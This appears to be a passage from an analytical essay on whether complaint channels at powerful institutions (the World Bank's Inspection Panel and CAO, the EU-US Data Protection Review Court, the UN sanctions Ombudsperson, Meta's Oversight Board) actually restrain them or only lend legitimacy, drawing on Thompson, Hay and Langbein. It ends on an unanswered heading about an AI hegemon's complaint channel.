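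Rivals can also weaken a complaint channel together. Hunter (2019) reported in *The World Bank Considers Stepping Back from Accountability* that the Panel's supporters wanted it to monitor whether the Bank kept its promises to complainants, but some borrowers and Bank staff opposed the idea. By then, the Board had spent nearly two years on the question. A government that expects complaints against it has a reason to keep the Panel weak, and other members may give in because they want that government's support on something else.

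Finally, most principals are also somebody's agents. The Bank's directors answer to governments, and democratic governments answer to voters. A complaint that the Board ignores may still embarrass a finance minister in Berlin or Washington, who can send their country's director new instructions. This gives complainants several chances to find someone who cares, though each step takes time and the voters live far from the project.

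In China the chain ends with the party's leaders, who face no competitive election. They still face some pressure, since severe pollution led to years of public anger and unrest, which gave them a reason to tighten the rules that Buntaine and colleagues' volunteers later helped to enforce. But the prospect of people acting together was what restrained them. A complaint channel might add to that pressure by showing people how many others are angry. It might equally reduce the pressure, if officials settle each grievance before the people who share it have met.

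## Whether a channel can lend legitimacy without restraining anyone

Leaders who settle grievances one at a time still need people to believe that the settlements are fair, and people may not keep believing this unless the leaders give up something that matters to them. A complaint channel that never restrained anyone important might therefore fail to lend legitimacy, which is a problem for the critics' conclusion that these channels legitimate power without restraining it.

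The historian E. P. Thompson made this argument about the law in *Whigs and Hunters* (1975). The book is about the Black Act of 1723, which extended the death penalty to deer stealing, tree cutting and other acts by people who were losing their traditional rights in the English forests. Thompson was a Marxist and thought it a bad law made by bad legislators. According to Cole's *An Unqualified Human Good* (2001), Thompson had been close to dismissing all law as a tool of the ruling class until his wife, the historian Dorothy Thompson, argued him out of it. He then added a closing section defending the rule of law, which dismayed many of his colleagues on the left.

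### Why law must sometimes bind the rulers

*The rhetoric and the rules of a society*, on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, reprints the main passages of that section.

1. The gentry of eighteenth-century England ruled mainly through the rituals of the law, and relied less on soldiers, priests or economic pressure.
2. Most people have a strong sense of justice, at least about their own interests, and a man in a wig will not fool them for long.
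3. Law that is plainly partial will therefore "mask nothing, legitimize nothing".
4. To seem just, courts must follow their own rules and standards of fairness, and must sometimes actually be just.
5. So rulers who use the law to legitimate their power must sometimes let it bind them.

Thompson had evidence for the last two steps. Tenants with customary rights to land fought for them in court if they could find "a purse and a lawyer", and occasionally won. The rulers also held back from torture, arbitrary imprisonment and the use of troops against crowds. When radicals challenged them at the end of the century, the rulers had to choose between governing by force and obeying their own rules, and in Thompson's words they "surrendered to the law".

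He added that some people who spend years mastering the law will come to believe in it. This can happen in a complaint office too. The head of the CAO resigned when IFC's Board rejected her office's findings on the Cambodian loans, which suggests she did not think the procedure was only for show.

The weak point in Thompson's argument is the word "sometimes", because he did not say how often the law must bind the rulers, or on what. He admitted that the same courts helped landowners to extinguish common rights, which was worth far more to them than the cases they lost. Adrian Merritt, one of the Marxist critics whom Cole discusses, replied that small legal victories pacify the poor while the system goes on working for the rich. The legal historian Morton Horwitz objected that equal rules also favour people shrewd and wealthy enough to manipulate them.

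Part of this disagreement is about what to compare the law with. Thompson compared it with arbitrary power, and had Stalin's Russia and Nazi Germany in mind. Merritt accepted that the rule of law was better than some kinds of arbitrary power, but saw little reason for enthusiasm in that. The formula for restraint favours Thompson here, because it compares what the powerful did with what they would otherwise have done, not with what a just society would have done. However, his argument is weaker for complaint channels than for courts, because a court's judgment binds a landowner, while the World Bank can reject its Inspection Panel's findings without breaking any law.

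### Pardons that strengthened authority

The historian Douglas Hay described a way for rulers to gain legitimacy without binding themselves. Between 1688 and 1820 Parliament increased capital offences from about 50 to more than 200, nearly all of them against property. Yet executions stayed fairly stable for much of the eighteenth century, because roughly half of those condemned received a pardon, usually on condition that they went to the colonies. Reformers argued that milder and more certain punishments would protect property better, but Parliament repealed none of the capital statutes until 1808.

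Hay (1975), in *Property, Authority and the Criminal Law*, attributed this resistance to the value of discretion. A fixed code would have punished thieves more reliably but taken away the gentry's power to show mercy. A labourer facing the gallows needed a man of property to petition for him. He owed his life to that gentleman and to the king if the petition succeeded, and people blamed the king's determination rather than the gentleman if it failed. Some prosecutors made thieves they had forgiven sign letters of apology and gratitude, then had the letters printed in the county newspaper.

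Judges also used mercy to control crowds. During the food riots of 1756, Justice Willes convicted four rioters at Warwick and ordered two executed. He announced that he would ask the king to pardon the other two if the riots had stopped by a week from the following Monday, and would otherwise hang them.

These pardons saved lives, and the gentry gave up very little for them. Because no rule required the pardons, they also earned gratitude, which people seldom feel when they get what they are legally entitled to. IFC's Board did something similar when it denied any breach of policy over the Cambodian loans but helped the complainants as an exception.

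Hay also thought that a few striking cases could persuade people for decades that the law was legitimate. In 1760 Lord Ferrers was hanged "like a common criminal" for murdering his steward. Pamphlets in the 1790s still cited his death as proof that English law treated rich and poor alike. Hay concluded that the law did not have to be "wholly consistent" to persuade people.

This is a serious challenge to Thompson, but the two historians were closer than they may appear, because Hay's rulers also had to hold back. The Cornish gentry persuaded a judge not to hang a rioter's body in chains because they feared provoking more disorder, and Hay thought that scores of executions in each county would have revolted the people. Belief did restrain the rulers, but often through their fear of a crowd rather than any rule.

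### Langbein's reply

The legal historian John Langbein thought Hay had misread the courts. For *Albion's Fatal Flaws* (Langbein 1983), he examined 177 cases from four sessions of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, between 1754 and 1756. He used pamphlet reports of the trials and the shorthand notes of one of the judges, Sir Dudley Ryder.

The prosecutors were mostly small shopkeepers, artisans and innkeepers, not gentlemen exercising power over the poor. Juries acquitted 84 of the 203 people accused and convicted many others on a lesser charge to avoid a death sentence. When the Speaker of the House of Commons and the lord lieutenant of Surrey asked Ryder to spare a highway robber, he found no reason for mercy and the man hanged. But another highway robber, who had stolen because he was destitute and his wife was about to give birth, received a free pardon.

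Langbein also cited a count by the historian P. J. R. King of the reasons for mercy in official papers from 1784 to 1787. Good character appeared 126 times, youth, old age or infirmity 61 times, the circumstances of the crime 56 times, and poverty 33 times. The respectability of the convict or his family appeared only 13 times. This damages Hay's claim that petitioners pleaded respectability at length and hardly ever mentioned poverty. However, the count would miss influence that nobody wrote down, and it shows only how often people gave a reason, not how much it mattered.

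If Langbein is right, the pardons were fairer than Hay supposed. They could still have strengthened the authority of those who granted them, since fair pardons also earn gratitude, but more of the resulting legitimacy would have been deserved.

Langbein's more general objection is to what he called the "legitimation trick". Hay treated acquittals on technicalities as a way of making class rule look just, but Langbein argued that lynching paupers without trial would also have counted as proof of class rule. He concluded that a theory that fits every possible record explains none of them, and so is not really about the evidence. Hay was still answering commentators on the essay thirty years later, in *Writing About the Death Penalty* (2006).

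Critics of grievance mechanisms can treat any outcome as evidence for their view. If a bank rejects a complaint, they call the bank callous, and if it pays, they say it is buying legitimacy. To avoid this, they need to say beforehand which concessions they expect an institution to make and which they expect it to refuse.

### A model of concessions

To derive such a prediction, suppose an institution gains 10 units if the public believes it is accountable. It can make forty small concessions, such as refunds and apologies, and lose 0.1 units on each, or make one large concession, such as giving up a dam, and lose 12. Some audiences believe the institution once they have seen forty concessions, while others believe it only after a large one.

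| What the institution concedes | Cost | Net result if the audience counts concessions | Net result if the audience credits only large ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forty small things | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | −4 |
| One large thing | 12 | −12 | 10 − 12 = −2 |

If the audience counts concessions regardless of their size, the institution does best by making only small ones and gains 6 units, as the critics should predict. If the audience credits only large concessions, the institution does best by conceding nothing. It would then lose from an honest channel unless being believed was worth more than 12 units. If being believed were worth 15, giving up the dam would leave the institution 3 units better off.

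Thompson was therefore right that an institution cannot fool a demanding audience without making substantial concessions, but he did not allow for institutions that decide those concessions are too great, or for audiences that are easy to please. Some people believe in an institution as soon as it has a complaint channel, as did the American judges who trusted employers' grievance procedures without examining them. With such an audience, the institution gains all 10 units without conceding anything.

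Even small concessions are a kind of restraint if the institution would not otherwise have made them. They may also help complainants more than they burden the institution, as a pardon did. So in the model, an institution can gain a great deal of legitimacy with very little restraint, but it can gain legitimacy with no restraint at all only where people never look at what the channel does.

How much restraint an institution must accept to gain legitimacy depends on what its audience can see. In Thompson's second step, people judged the law by how it treated them, and a forester knew whether he had lost his right to cut turf. The World Bank depends much more on convincing legislators and taxpayers in the countries that fund it, who live far from its dams. They may hear that the Bank has investigated a complaint but not what the villagers got. Campaigners and journalists can make this audience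 more demanding by publishing the results, as Accountability Counsel did when it found that only about a tenth of closed complaints led to a completed commitment.

Whether a channel restrains an institution also depends on how much the institution needs to be believed. If the value of belief falls from 10 to 3, the institution loses more from even the forty small concessions than it gains, and if it cares only about its own gain, it will stop making them. Real institutions may take longer to stop, because they have published rules and employ people who believe in them. But a channel's past record is a poor guide to how it will work once the institution has secured its funding or no longer fears its opponents.

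### Whether institutions set up channels for show

Some critics think institutions create complaint channels to look accountable. Lall's study of 52 international institutions is the best test of this claim. He scored each institution out of 25 every year on five kinds of accountability mechanism, including complaint channels. He then compared each institution with itself over time, allowing for trends that affected all of them.

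Lall found that an increase of about 50 per cent in the number of campaign groups working on an institution's issues went with an extra rise of 0.33 points in its score in a year, which is a lot because scores usually changed slowly. Groups might have formed because institutions were opening up, but the link became stronger when Lall used methods designed to rule this out, including one based on the worldwide spread of telephones.

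Organised pressure therefore seems to come before reform. After the scandal over the Narmada dam, the World Bank's senior management strongly opposed the campaigners' demands. The United States, Japan and Western European governments overcame this opposition by threatening to reduce the Bank's funding. In terms of the model, the threat made being believed worth more to the Bank than what it would give up by conceding.

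The link between pressure and grievance mechanisms does not by itself refute the critics, because an institution might create a mechanism just to quiet campaigners. Lall also found that the link was stronger where member governments find an institution's work hard to monitor. This is better evidence against the critics, because a mechanism created for show would be just as useful where governments can watch the staff directly.

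Two United Nations bodies, UNCTAD, which deals with trade and development, and UNIDO, which promotes industry, faced calls for abolition around the time of the Narmada campaign. If institutions adopted grievance mechanisms to save their reputations, these two had strong reason to do so, but neither made meaningful reforms. Government delegates told Lall that they could already see what the staff were doing. A delegate to the World Trade Organization likewise asked what the point of an Inspection Panel would be when all the staff worked in Geneva, "right in front of our eyes".

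The governments behind the World Bank's Panel apparently wanted it for supervision. Shortly before its creation, the American director told the Board that it would improve the directors' ability to oversee the institution. But the pattern may have another explanation, because institutions that run distant projects are also the most likely to harm people, for instance by flooding a village, and so give more people reason to complain. Lall's study also covers why institutions adopted these mechanisms, not what the mechanisms did afterwards. Governments can create a channel to monitor their staff and later find that it is mainly useful for reassuring voters.

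### The merger of the World Bank Group's mechanisms

On 8 June 2026 the Boards of the World Bank Group's lending, investment and insurance arms voted to merge three complaint channels (the Inspection Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the CAO) into one. The decision followed more than a year of deliberation and was part of an effort by the Group's president, Ajay Banga, to streamline its work.

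The Boards settled the outline of the new mechanism, and the World Bank (2026) announced it the next day. The mechanism will review compliance, help resolve disputes and give advice. It will be independent of management and report directly to the Boards, which are to recruit a vice president to lead it. The Boards also promised "non-regression", meaning the new rules should not be weaker than the old ones.

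The decision left most of the details for later. In July the Bretton Woods Project reported that the policy for the new mechanism was still unwritten. Danny Bradlow, who helped found the Panel, said it was unclear whether the office that investigates the Bank would be truly independent. He thought independence would require that the Boards appoint the office, that it report only to them, and that management have no say over its operations. More than 50 civil society groups asked the Boards to confirm that outsiders would help choose the new head, as the CAO's policy already requires and the Group's own task force had recommended.

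The three existing offices keep their current rules until the new policy takes effect, and the merger does not affect cases already open. A villager with a complaint about a Bank-financed dam still takes it to the Panel.

The promise of non-regression is also unclear, because the CAO has wider powers than the Panel. A single policy that followed the Panel's rules would be a step backwards for people harmed by IFC's investments, but not for people harmed by the Bank's loans to governments.

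Campaigners disagreed about whether to merge the offices. Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability system* (2026) supported a merger on the grounds that the existing system "routinely fails to deliver remedy". In Bolivia, for example, the Panel found that a road project had caused harm because management failed to follow its own policies, but the communities say they have received no redress. The Inter-American Development Bank already has one office for its public and private lending, with fewer procedural hurdles.

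### What the campaigners conceded

Five other groups, including Urgewald and Accountability Counsel, asked the Bank's shareholders in May to delay the decision on compliance review. They would accept a merged administration and did not insist on keeping a three-member panel, but they wanted to give the Panel and the CAO's investigators a year to design a joint system. Their open statement, published by Urgewald, described in some detail what the Bank had gained from the mechanisms.

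According to the statement, the mechanisms had given the Bank "a credible claim to accountability and legitimacy". Donor countries had used that claim to justify their continued support, and groups that deeply distrusted the Bank had still taken part in its processes because of it. People also cited it when asked why the Bank should be immune from lawsuits.

The statement strongly supports the critics' account of what an institution gains from a complaint channel. Two of these benefits, the cooperation of opponents and protection from the courts, may have reduced the pressure on the Bank. Its authors also knew that the system they credited with these benefits leaves most complainants without a remedy.

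But the statement also gives Thompson some support. The groups that issued it thought the claim credible because the mechanisms had documented harm for over thirty years and "forced institutional responses". These groups know far more about the system than most people do, so they did not believe the claim out of ignorance. They also warned that it would lose its credibility if the Bank weakened the mechanisms. That is close to Thompson's view that a procedure can persuade attentive people only if it sometimes binds the powerful.

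However, the statement lobbied shareholders by arguing that a weaker mechanism would harm the Bank, so the campaigners who wrote it had good reason to stress how much legitimacy was at stake. It is better evidence of what well-informed campaigners were willing to say in the Bank's favor than of what the wider public believed.

On balance, this evidence counts against the claim that a channel can convince informed people while restraining nobody, but it does not show that the Bank gave up nearly as much as it gained. Published findings and occasional policy changes seem to have been enough to keep many sceptics engaged, even though remedies were rare.

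The Boards went ahead with the merger a few weeks later. They may have expected it to strengthen the Bank's claim to be accountable, or cared less about that claim than the campaigners hoped. The statement itself warned that "the political winds have shifted". The new policy should be better evidence than the vote, especially on points that few outsiders follow. If it required the Board's approval for every investigation, Accountability Counsel would notice at once, but most taxpayers in the donor countries would know only that the Bank still had a complaint office.

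## Complaint channels open to foreigners at a dominant state, council or company

The World Bank's directors answer to governments that can withhold its funding, and villagers have sometimes persuaded those governments to act. Other institutions have no such obvious superior. No foreign court can give orders to American intelligence agencies, no other UN body can overrule the Security Council, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. All three still have a channel for complaints from outsiders.

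### A surveillance court for Europeans

European Union (EU) law lets companies send personal data freely to a foreign country only if the European Commission finds that the country protects the data adequately. Max Schrems is an Austrian privacy campaigner whose cases have twice led the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, to strike down such a finding for the United States. The second judgment, Schrems II, ended the Privacy Shield arrangement in July 2020. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the court ruled that American surveillance fell short of EU standards on privacy and redress.

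Under the Privacy Shield, an ombudsperson in the US State Department looked into Europeans' complaints about spying. The court faulted this arrangement mainly because the Secretary of State appointed the ombudsperson and could dismiss her without any special safeguard, and because she could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

President Biden responded in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086, which requires surveillance to be necessary for an approved intelligence priority and proportionate to it. According to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, the Attorney General created the Data Protection Review Court (DPRC) by regulation, and the Commission based a new finding of adequacy on these changes. The new Data Privacy Framework began in July 2023.

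The US Department of Justice's *DPRC Resources* describes a two-stage procedure. A person in France who suspects American surveillance complains to the French data protection authority, which checks the complaint and forwards it to a civil liberties officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. That officer investigates whether an agency broke American law. The complainant and the agencies then have 60 days to ask the Data Protection Review Court (DPRC) for a review. Three judges decide the case with help from a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance who argues for the complainant's interests. The advocate is not the complainant's own lawyer and may send the complainant only written questions, after officials check them for secrets.

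The complainant learns almost nothing from the result. In every case the court reports that its review "either did not identify any covered violations" or led to an order for "appropriate remediation". Someone whose messages an agency unlawfully collected and has now deleted gets the same reply as someone who was never watched. There is a good reason for the vague reply, since a clearer one would help foreign spies find out whether the Americans had noticed them. But it also means that complainants can't prove to a journalist that they won, and nobody outside the system can count how often complainants win.

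The DPRC repairs the two faults of its predecessor, at least on paper. The Attorney General appoints its judges for renewable four-year terms but may remove them only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity, and their rulings bind the agencies. However, the court rests on an executive order and a regulation, both of which the executive branch can change without Congress. It can also find a violation only where an agency broke American rules, so a complainant cannot win by arguing that the United States should not collect foreigners' messages at all.

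Most foreigners cannot use the court either, because the Attorney General must first designate their country, after finding among other things that this would advance American national interests. The designated countries are those of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, all of which could have restricted the flow of data to American companies.

DataGuidance reported that the system had received no qualifying complaints by 5 November 2024. A year later it had received one, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB 2025), an American agency that monitors counter-terrorism programmes. The civil liberties officer was still working on that complaint, so after more than two years the DPRC had never had a complainant's case to review. The lack of complaints need not mean that Europeans are content, because the targets of secret surveillance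 seldom know about it, and a person who suspects it has little reason to use a procedure that will not confirm the suspicion.

### Latombe and the dismissals in Washington

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the new framework. He argued that the DPRC was not independent and that American agencies collected data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court rejected his case on 3 September 2025, holding that the United States offered protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, as A&O Shearman's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) reports. It found that the limits on removing the DPRC's judges protected their independence well enough, and that their reviewing the collection afterwards could make up for the lack of prior authorisation.

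The General Court assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, when the Commission approved the framework. That date mattered because President Trump removed the Democratic members of PCLOB in January 2025. The executive order requires the Attorney General to consult PCLOB before appointing judges to the redress system, and encourages PCLOB to check every year whether the system handles complaints properly.

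Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 a federal judge, Reggie Walton, ruled that the president had acted illegally. Walton wrote that unlimited power to dismiss members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The D.C. Circuit appeals court (2025) suspended his order that summer. It then put the case on hold pending a Supreme Court decision in a similar one (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*).

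In the similar case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld the president's dismissal, without cause, of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces companies' promises under the framework. In November 2026, James (2026) was still urging the courts to protect PCLOB in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. The dismissals had left PCLOB with one member, Beth Williams, and the 2026 items in its *Events and Press* name no other. They include reports on surveillance and on the FBI, but no review of the redress system.

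Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, asking the Court of Justice to set aside the judgment and annul the Commission's decision (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025). On 19 November 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported that the court had not yet ruled, that Schrems was drafting a third challenge, and that the EU's data protection regulators had asked the Commission in July to review the framework. EU and US officials said they were confident in it. A Commission official, Louisa Klingvall, argued that the Slaughter ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data.

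Klingvall's distinction is fair for the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies, not intelligence agencies. But the dismissals at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board do concern government access to data, and they removed most of the people who were supposed to tell Europeans whether the Data Protection Review Court works.

If the United States stopped honouring the DPRC's rulings, the EU could end the framework, which more than 3,700 organisations use. That would be a serious penalty, but it would also hurt European businesses, which gives the Commission a reason to avoid it. Because the rulings are secret, disobedience would also be hard to detect. Private litigants brought down the earlier frameworks when the Commission would not end them, and each case took years.

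All the visible changes came before anyone complained. American agencies finished rewriting their surveillance procedures to fit the executive order in July 2023. In September 2025, PCLOB (2025) released a staff review that noted no significant incident of non-compliance so far. If the new procedures have spared foreigners any surveillance, that is mainly because of Schrems II. The DPRC may also have had some deterrent effect, since officials who expect a judge to read their files may be more careful, but with only one complaint pending, they have little reason to expect it.

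### The Security Council's Ombudsperson

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people associated with Al-Qaida, which required every government to freeze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence, and he had no independent body to appeal to. He could only hope that a government would take up his case with the same committee, on which all fifteen Council members sit.

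Kadi sued the EU, which had frozen his assets by passing a regulation. A lower court held in 2005 that it had almost no power to review a measure that the Security Council required. In September 2008 the Court of Justice disagreed and annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi, because the EU had given him neither reasons nor a chance to defend himself. The court claimed no power over the Council itself. It left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct the procedural fault.

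The judgment threatened the whole sanctions system because it could have left European governments unable to lawfully freeze the assets of people on the list. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to hear petitions from people who wanted to leave the list. At first, the Ombudsperson could investigate and write a report, but any one of the Council's fifteen members could still keep the petitioner on the list by refusing to agree to the removal.

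Two later events followed the same pattern. In September 2010 the EU's General Court annulled the renewed freeze on Kadi's assets and found that the new office was no substitute for judicial review. In June 2011 the Council reversed the voting rule. Since then, when the Ombudsperson recommends removing someone from the list, they come off after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep them on. A single member can still refer the case to the full Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping someone on the list, they stay.

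The reversal put the burden of persuasion on the member that objects to removing a name. If fourteen members favored removal and one did not, the old rule let that member prevail simply by objecting. Now it has to take the dispute to the Council and defend its objection before the other fourteen. During the office's first years, no member overturned a recommendation to remove a name.

Anyone on the list may petition the Ombudsperson, whatever their nationality. The Secretary-General appoints the Ombudsperson after consulting the committee. Successive Ombudspersons have complained that their consultant contracts give the office too little protection.

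The UN publishes running totals of petitions, so the results for each period are the differences between successive totals in United Nations (2018, 2021, 2024).

| Period | Petitions decided | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to February 2018 | 74 | 57 | 77% |
| February 2018 to 2021 | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| 2021 to 2024 | 14 | 6 | 43% |
| All years | 102 | 71 | 70% |

The 71 successful petitions took 66 people and 28 organisations off the list. Few complaint channels have such a high success rate, and removal makes a large difference, because a person on the list cannot freely use a bank account or travel abroad.

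The share of petitions granted has fallen by almost half, although the later periods contain only 14 cases each. People wrongly listed in the rush after September 2001 probably petitioned first, leaving mostly harder cases for later. A similar selection effect makes court statistics hard to interpret. Council members may also have become less worried about European judges.

Some of the 71 names would have come off the list anyway, since the committee can remove names without the Ombudsperson, but these cases are still better evidence of restraint than most of the evidence from the development banks. The committee lists people by consensus, so each successful petition reversed a decision made by the Council's own members, rather than just correcting an agent that had disobeyed them.

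The Council's concession was limited. It kept its power to list people, and the Ombudsperson may not rule on whether the sanctions are just. The concession applied only to the Al-Qaida list, which was the list at issue in the Kadi cases. People on the UN's other sanctions lists have no Ombudsperson.

States that need other governments to enforce their sanctions have the most to lose if the Ombudsperson's recommendations are rejected. No court can order the Council to remove a name from its sanctions list, but European courts can forbid European governments to enforce the listing. In its last Kadi judgment, in July 2013, the Court of Justice confirmed that it would keep reviewing the evidence itself. It found that the UN's procedure still did not provide effective judicial protection.

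### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created its Oversight Board after several years of criticism over misinformation, privacy and violence on its platforms. The Board began work in 2020 with academics, journalists and public figures as members. People who have used up Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to review the company's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The Board takes a few dozen cases a year out of hundreds of thousands of appeals.

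Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains that the Oversight Board's rulings on whether a post stays up are binding, while its recommendations about Meta's rules are not. In the Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, for example, it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a fake video that contained hate speech against refugees. Meta had to remove the video but did not have to change the rule or practice that had left it up.

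Meta chose the Oversight Board's first co-chairs, then chose the first members with them. The Board now selects new members, and the trustees of a fund that Meta pays for formally appoint them. The co-chairs have also joined the managers of the company that runs the Board, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*.

The Oversight Board and Meta both publish high figures for Meta's response to the Board's recommendations. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and lists 74 per cent as implemented, in progress or "work it already does". Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* counts 326 answered by the end of 2025 and says Meta has committed to implementing 80 per cent of them or exploring whether it can. Both figures include responses that do not restrain Meta, such as work it was already doing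 and promises to explore feasibility.

An appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 is more informative. It lists 89 recommendations that the company was still tracking.

| Subject | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 49 | 17 | 2 |

Meta had completed half of the recommendations about transparency but only 14 per cent of those about policy. These are not overall success rates, because the table leaves out recommendations that Meta finished or rejected earlier. Like the development banks' record, the figures suggest that a company finds it easier to publish more about its rules than to change them.

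Some recommendations changed policy. The Board's annual report credits the Board with the labels Meta now puts on content that AI has created or altered. In February 2024 the Board called Meta's rule on manipulated videos incoherent, and two months later Meta announced the labels. But governments were also demanding labels before a year of major elections, so Meta might well have adopted them anyway.

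### What the Board could not stop

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. Meta also allowed more hostile speech about immigrants and transgender people, and stopped searching automatically for many less serious violations. These were probably its largest changes to content policy since the Board began work.

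Meta can ask the Board for an advisory opinion before it changes a policy, but did not do so this time. The Board at first welcomed a new approach to fact-checking. In April 2025, more than three months after the new rules took effect, it criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without saying whether it had studied their effects on human rights. The Board recommended that Meta assess those effects.

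Some of the changes were in line with the Board's views, since it had often told Meta that it removed too much. The percentages still mean little, because the Board had almost no influence on these changes to the rules for billions of users, and one such change can outweigh dozens of completed recommendations.

The Board has seemed busier and more openly frustrated in 2026. It planned to start reviewing decisions about whole accounts, a common source of complaints (*Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026*, 2025). In June it said an account ban raised "serious questions" about due process (MediaPost, *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, 2026). In September, when Meta planned to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, the Board saw benefits for free expression but warned of the risks, according to a German news report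 (*Meta*, 2026).

In October the Oversight Board's co-chairs issued a statement criticising Meta's handling of elections and of the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta blamed technical faults for the removal of content linked to the movement, while its critics alleged suppression (Combs, 2026). A public statement is about the most the Board can do when Meta acts first and explains afterwards.

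Meta still gains from having the Oversight Board. Turner (2026), writing for the company in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says the Board has become "an industry-leading model of independent oversight" and that regulators are increasingly interested in it. If Meta ignored a binding ruling, it would lose that advantage, and members might resign. If it rejects a recommendation, it only has to answer publicly.

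### The three channels side by side

| | Data Protection Review Court | UN Ombudsperson | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | People in countries the Attorney General has designated | Anyone on the ISIL and Al-Qaida list | Users who have exhausted Meta's appeals |
| Who appoints the deciders | The Attorney General | The Secretary-General, after consulting the committee | Trustees of a fund that Meta pays for |
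| What binds | Rulings on the complaint | Recommendations to remove a name, unless the committee or Council overrules them | Rulings on posts, but not advice on policy |
| Latest figures | One qualifying complaint by November 2025 | 71 of 102 petitions granted by 2024 | 326 recommendations answered by the end of 2025 |
| What changed | American surveillance procedures, before any complaint | 66 people and 28 organisations left the list | Individual posts and some rules |
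| Who could punish refusal | EU courts and the Commission | Courts in countries that enforce the sanctions | Users, advertisers and regulators, if they care |

The DPRC has the strongest formal powers of the three but the fewest visible results. Its rulings are final, its judges have some protection from dismissal, and it can see secret files. The Ombudsperson can be overruled and has a weak contract, but has taken dozens of people off a list that the world's most powerful governments drew up. Formal independence therefore predicts results poorly, at least where few people can tell that they have grounds for complaint.

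### Whether the restraint came from outside

In two of the three cases, reform clearly followed a ruling by an outside court. The United States wrote new surveillance rules after Schrems II, and the Security Council created the Ombudsperson after the Court of Justice ruled for Kadi, then strengthened the office after he won again. The United States needed data from Europe, and the Security Council needed Europe to enforce its sanctions. Meta needed nothing comparable when it changed its rules in January 2025, and the Oversight Board could not prevent the change.

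Meta's behaviour in Europe also seems to fit this reading. The EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 per cent of a large platform's worldwide turnover. A year after the announcements, Meta told European officials that it was still evaluating how the announced changes should apply to its products there. But Meta at first ended fact-checking only in the United States, and kept it in many countries with far weaker regulators than the EU's. Caution about an unfamiliar system might explain the delay just as well as fear of a fine.

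Kadi's own case is the best evidence against this reading. He won in the Court of Justice in 2008 and in the General Court in 2010, yet he stayed on the UN's list until October 2012, when the committee removed him after the Ombudsperson had reviewed his petition. European judges could unfreeze his money in Europe, but they had no power over his assets or his freedom to travel elsewhere. Most of the other successful petitioners had never won a judgment. The courts may have forced the Council to open the channel, but petitioners could get off the UN list through the channel, which no court could order.

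The threat of more court judgments, which a defender of the courts' role might say lay behind every petition, does not explain Meta's response to one of the Oversight Board's rulings. Meta had treated a post containing the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei", literally "death to Khamenei", as a threat of violence and removed it. The Board decided that protesters meant "down with" the country's leader, and Meta changed its practice. Instagram posts with the phrase then rose by 29 per cent, according to the Board's five-year report. No court or regulator had ordered the change, and Meta had no advertising business in Iran to protect.

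This case is clearer than the Ombudsperson's but much smaller. Mass protests in Iran could have increased the number of posts by themselves. Meta also gave up very little under the ruling, and an institution can make concessions that small whether or not anyone is pressing it.

It may be a mistake to divide the credit between the European courts and the Ombudsperson. Suppose that an innocent person on the sanctions list has no chance of getting off it without help, a 0.2 chance if only the courts can intervene, a 0.1 chance if only the Ombudsperson can, and a 0.7 chance with both. Abolishing the Ombudsperson would lower the chance by 0.5, and ending the courts' review would lower it by 0.6. These losses add up to more than 0.7 because each depends on the other for most of its effect. With numbers like these, it is true to credit either one with the removal, and a government that abolished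 either could destroy most of the restraint.

A complaint channel can also weaken outside court review. The Court of Justice refused to treat the Ombudsperson as a substitute for its own review, so pressure on the Security Council continued after the office opened. The General Court, by contrast, accepted the DPRC as adequate before it had handled any complainant's case. If the Court of Justice agrees, the United States will have secured the free flow of European data partly through a court that hardly anyone has used. Without the DPRC, the Commission would have found it very hard to approve the framework, and the United States might have had to offer tighter limits on the surveillance itself.

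## Would an AI hegemon's complaint channel restrain it?

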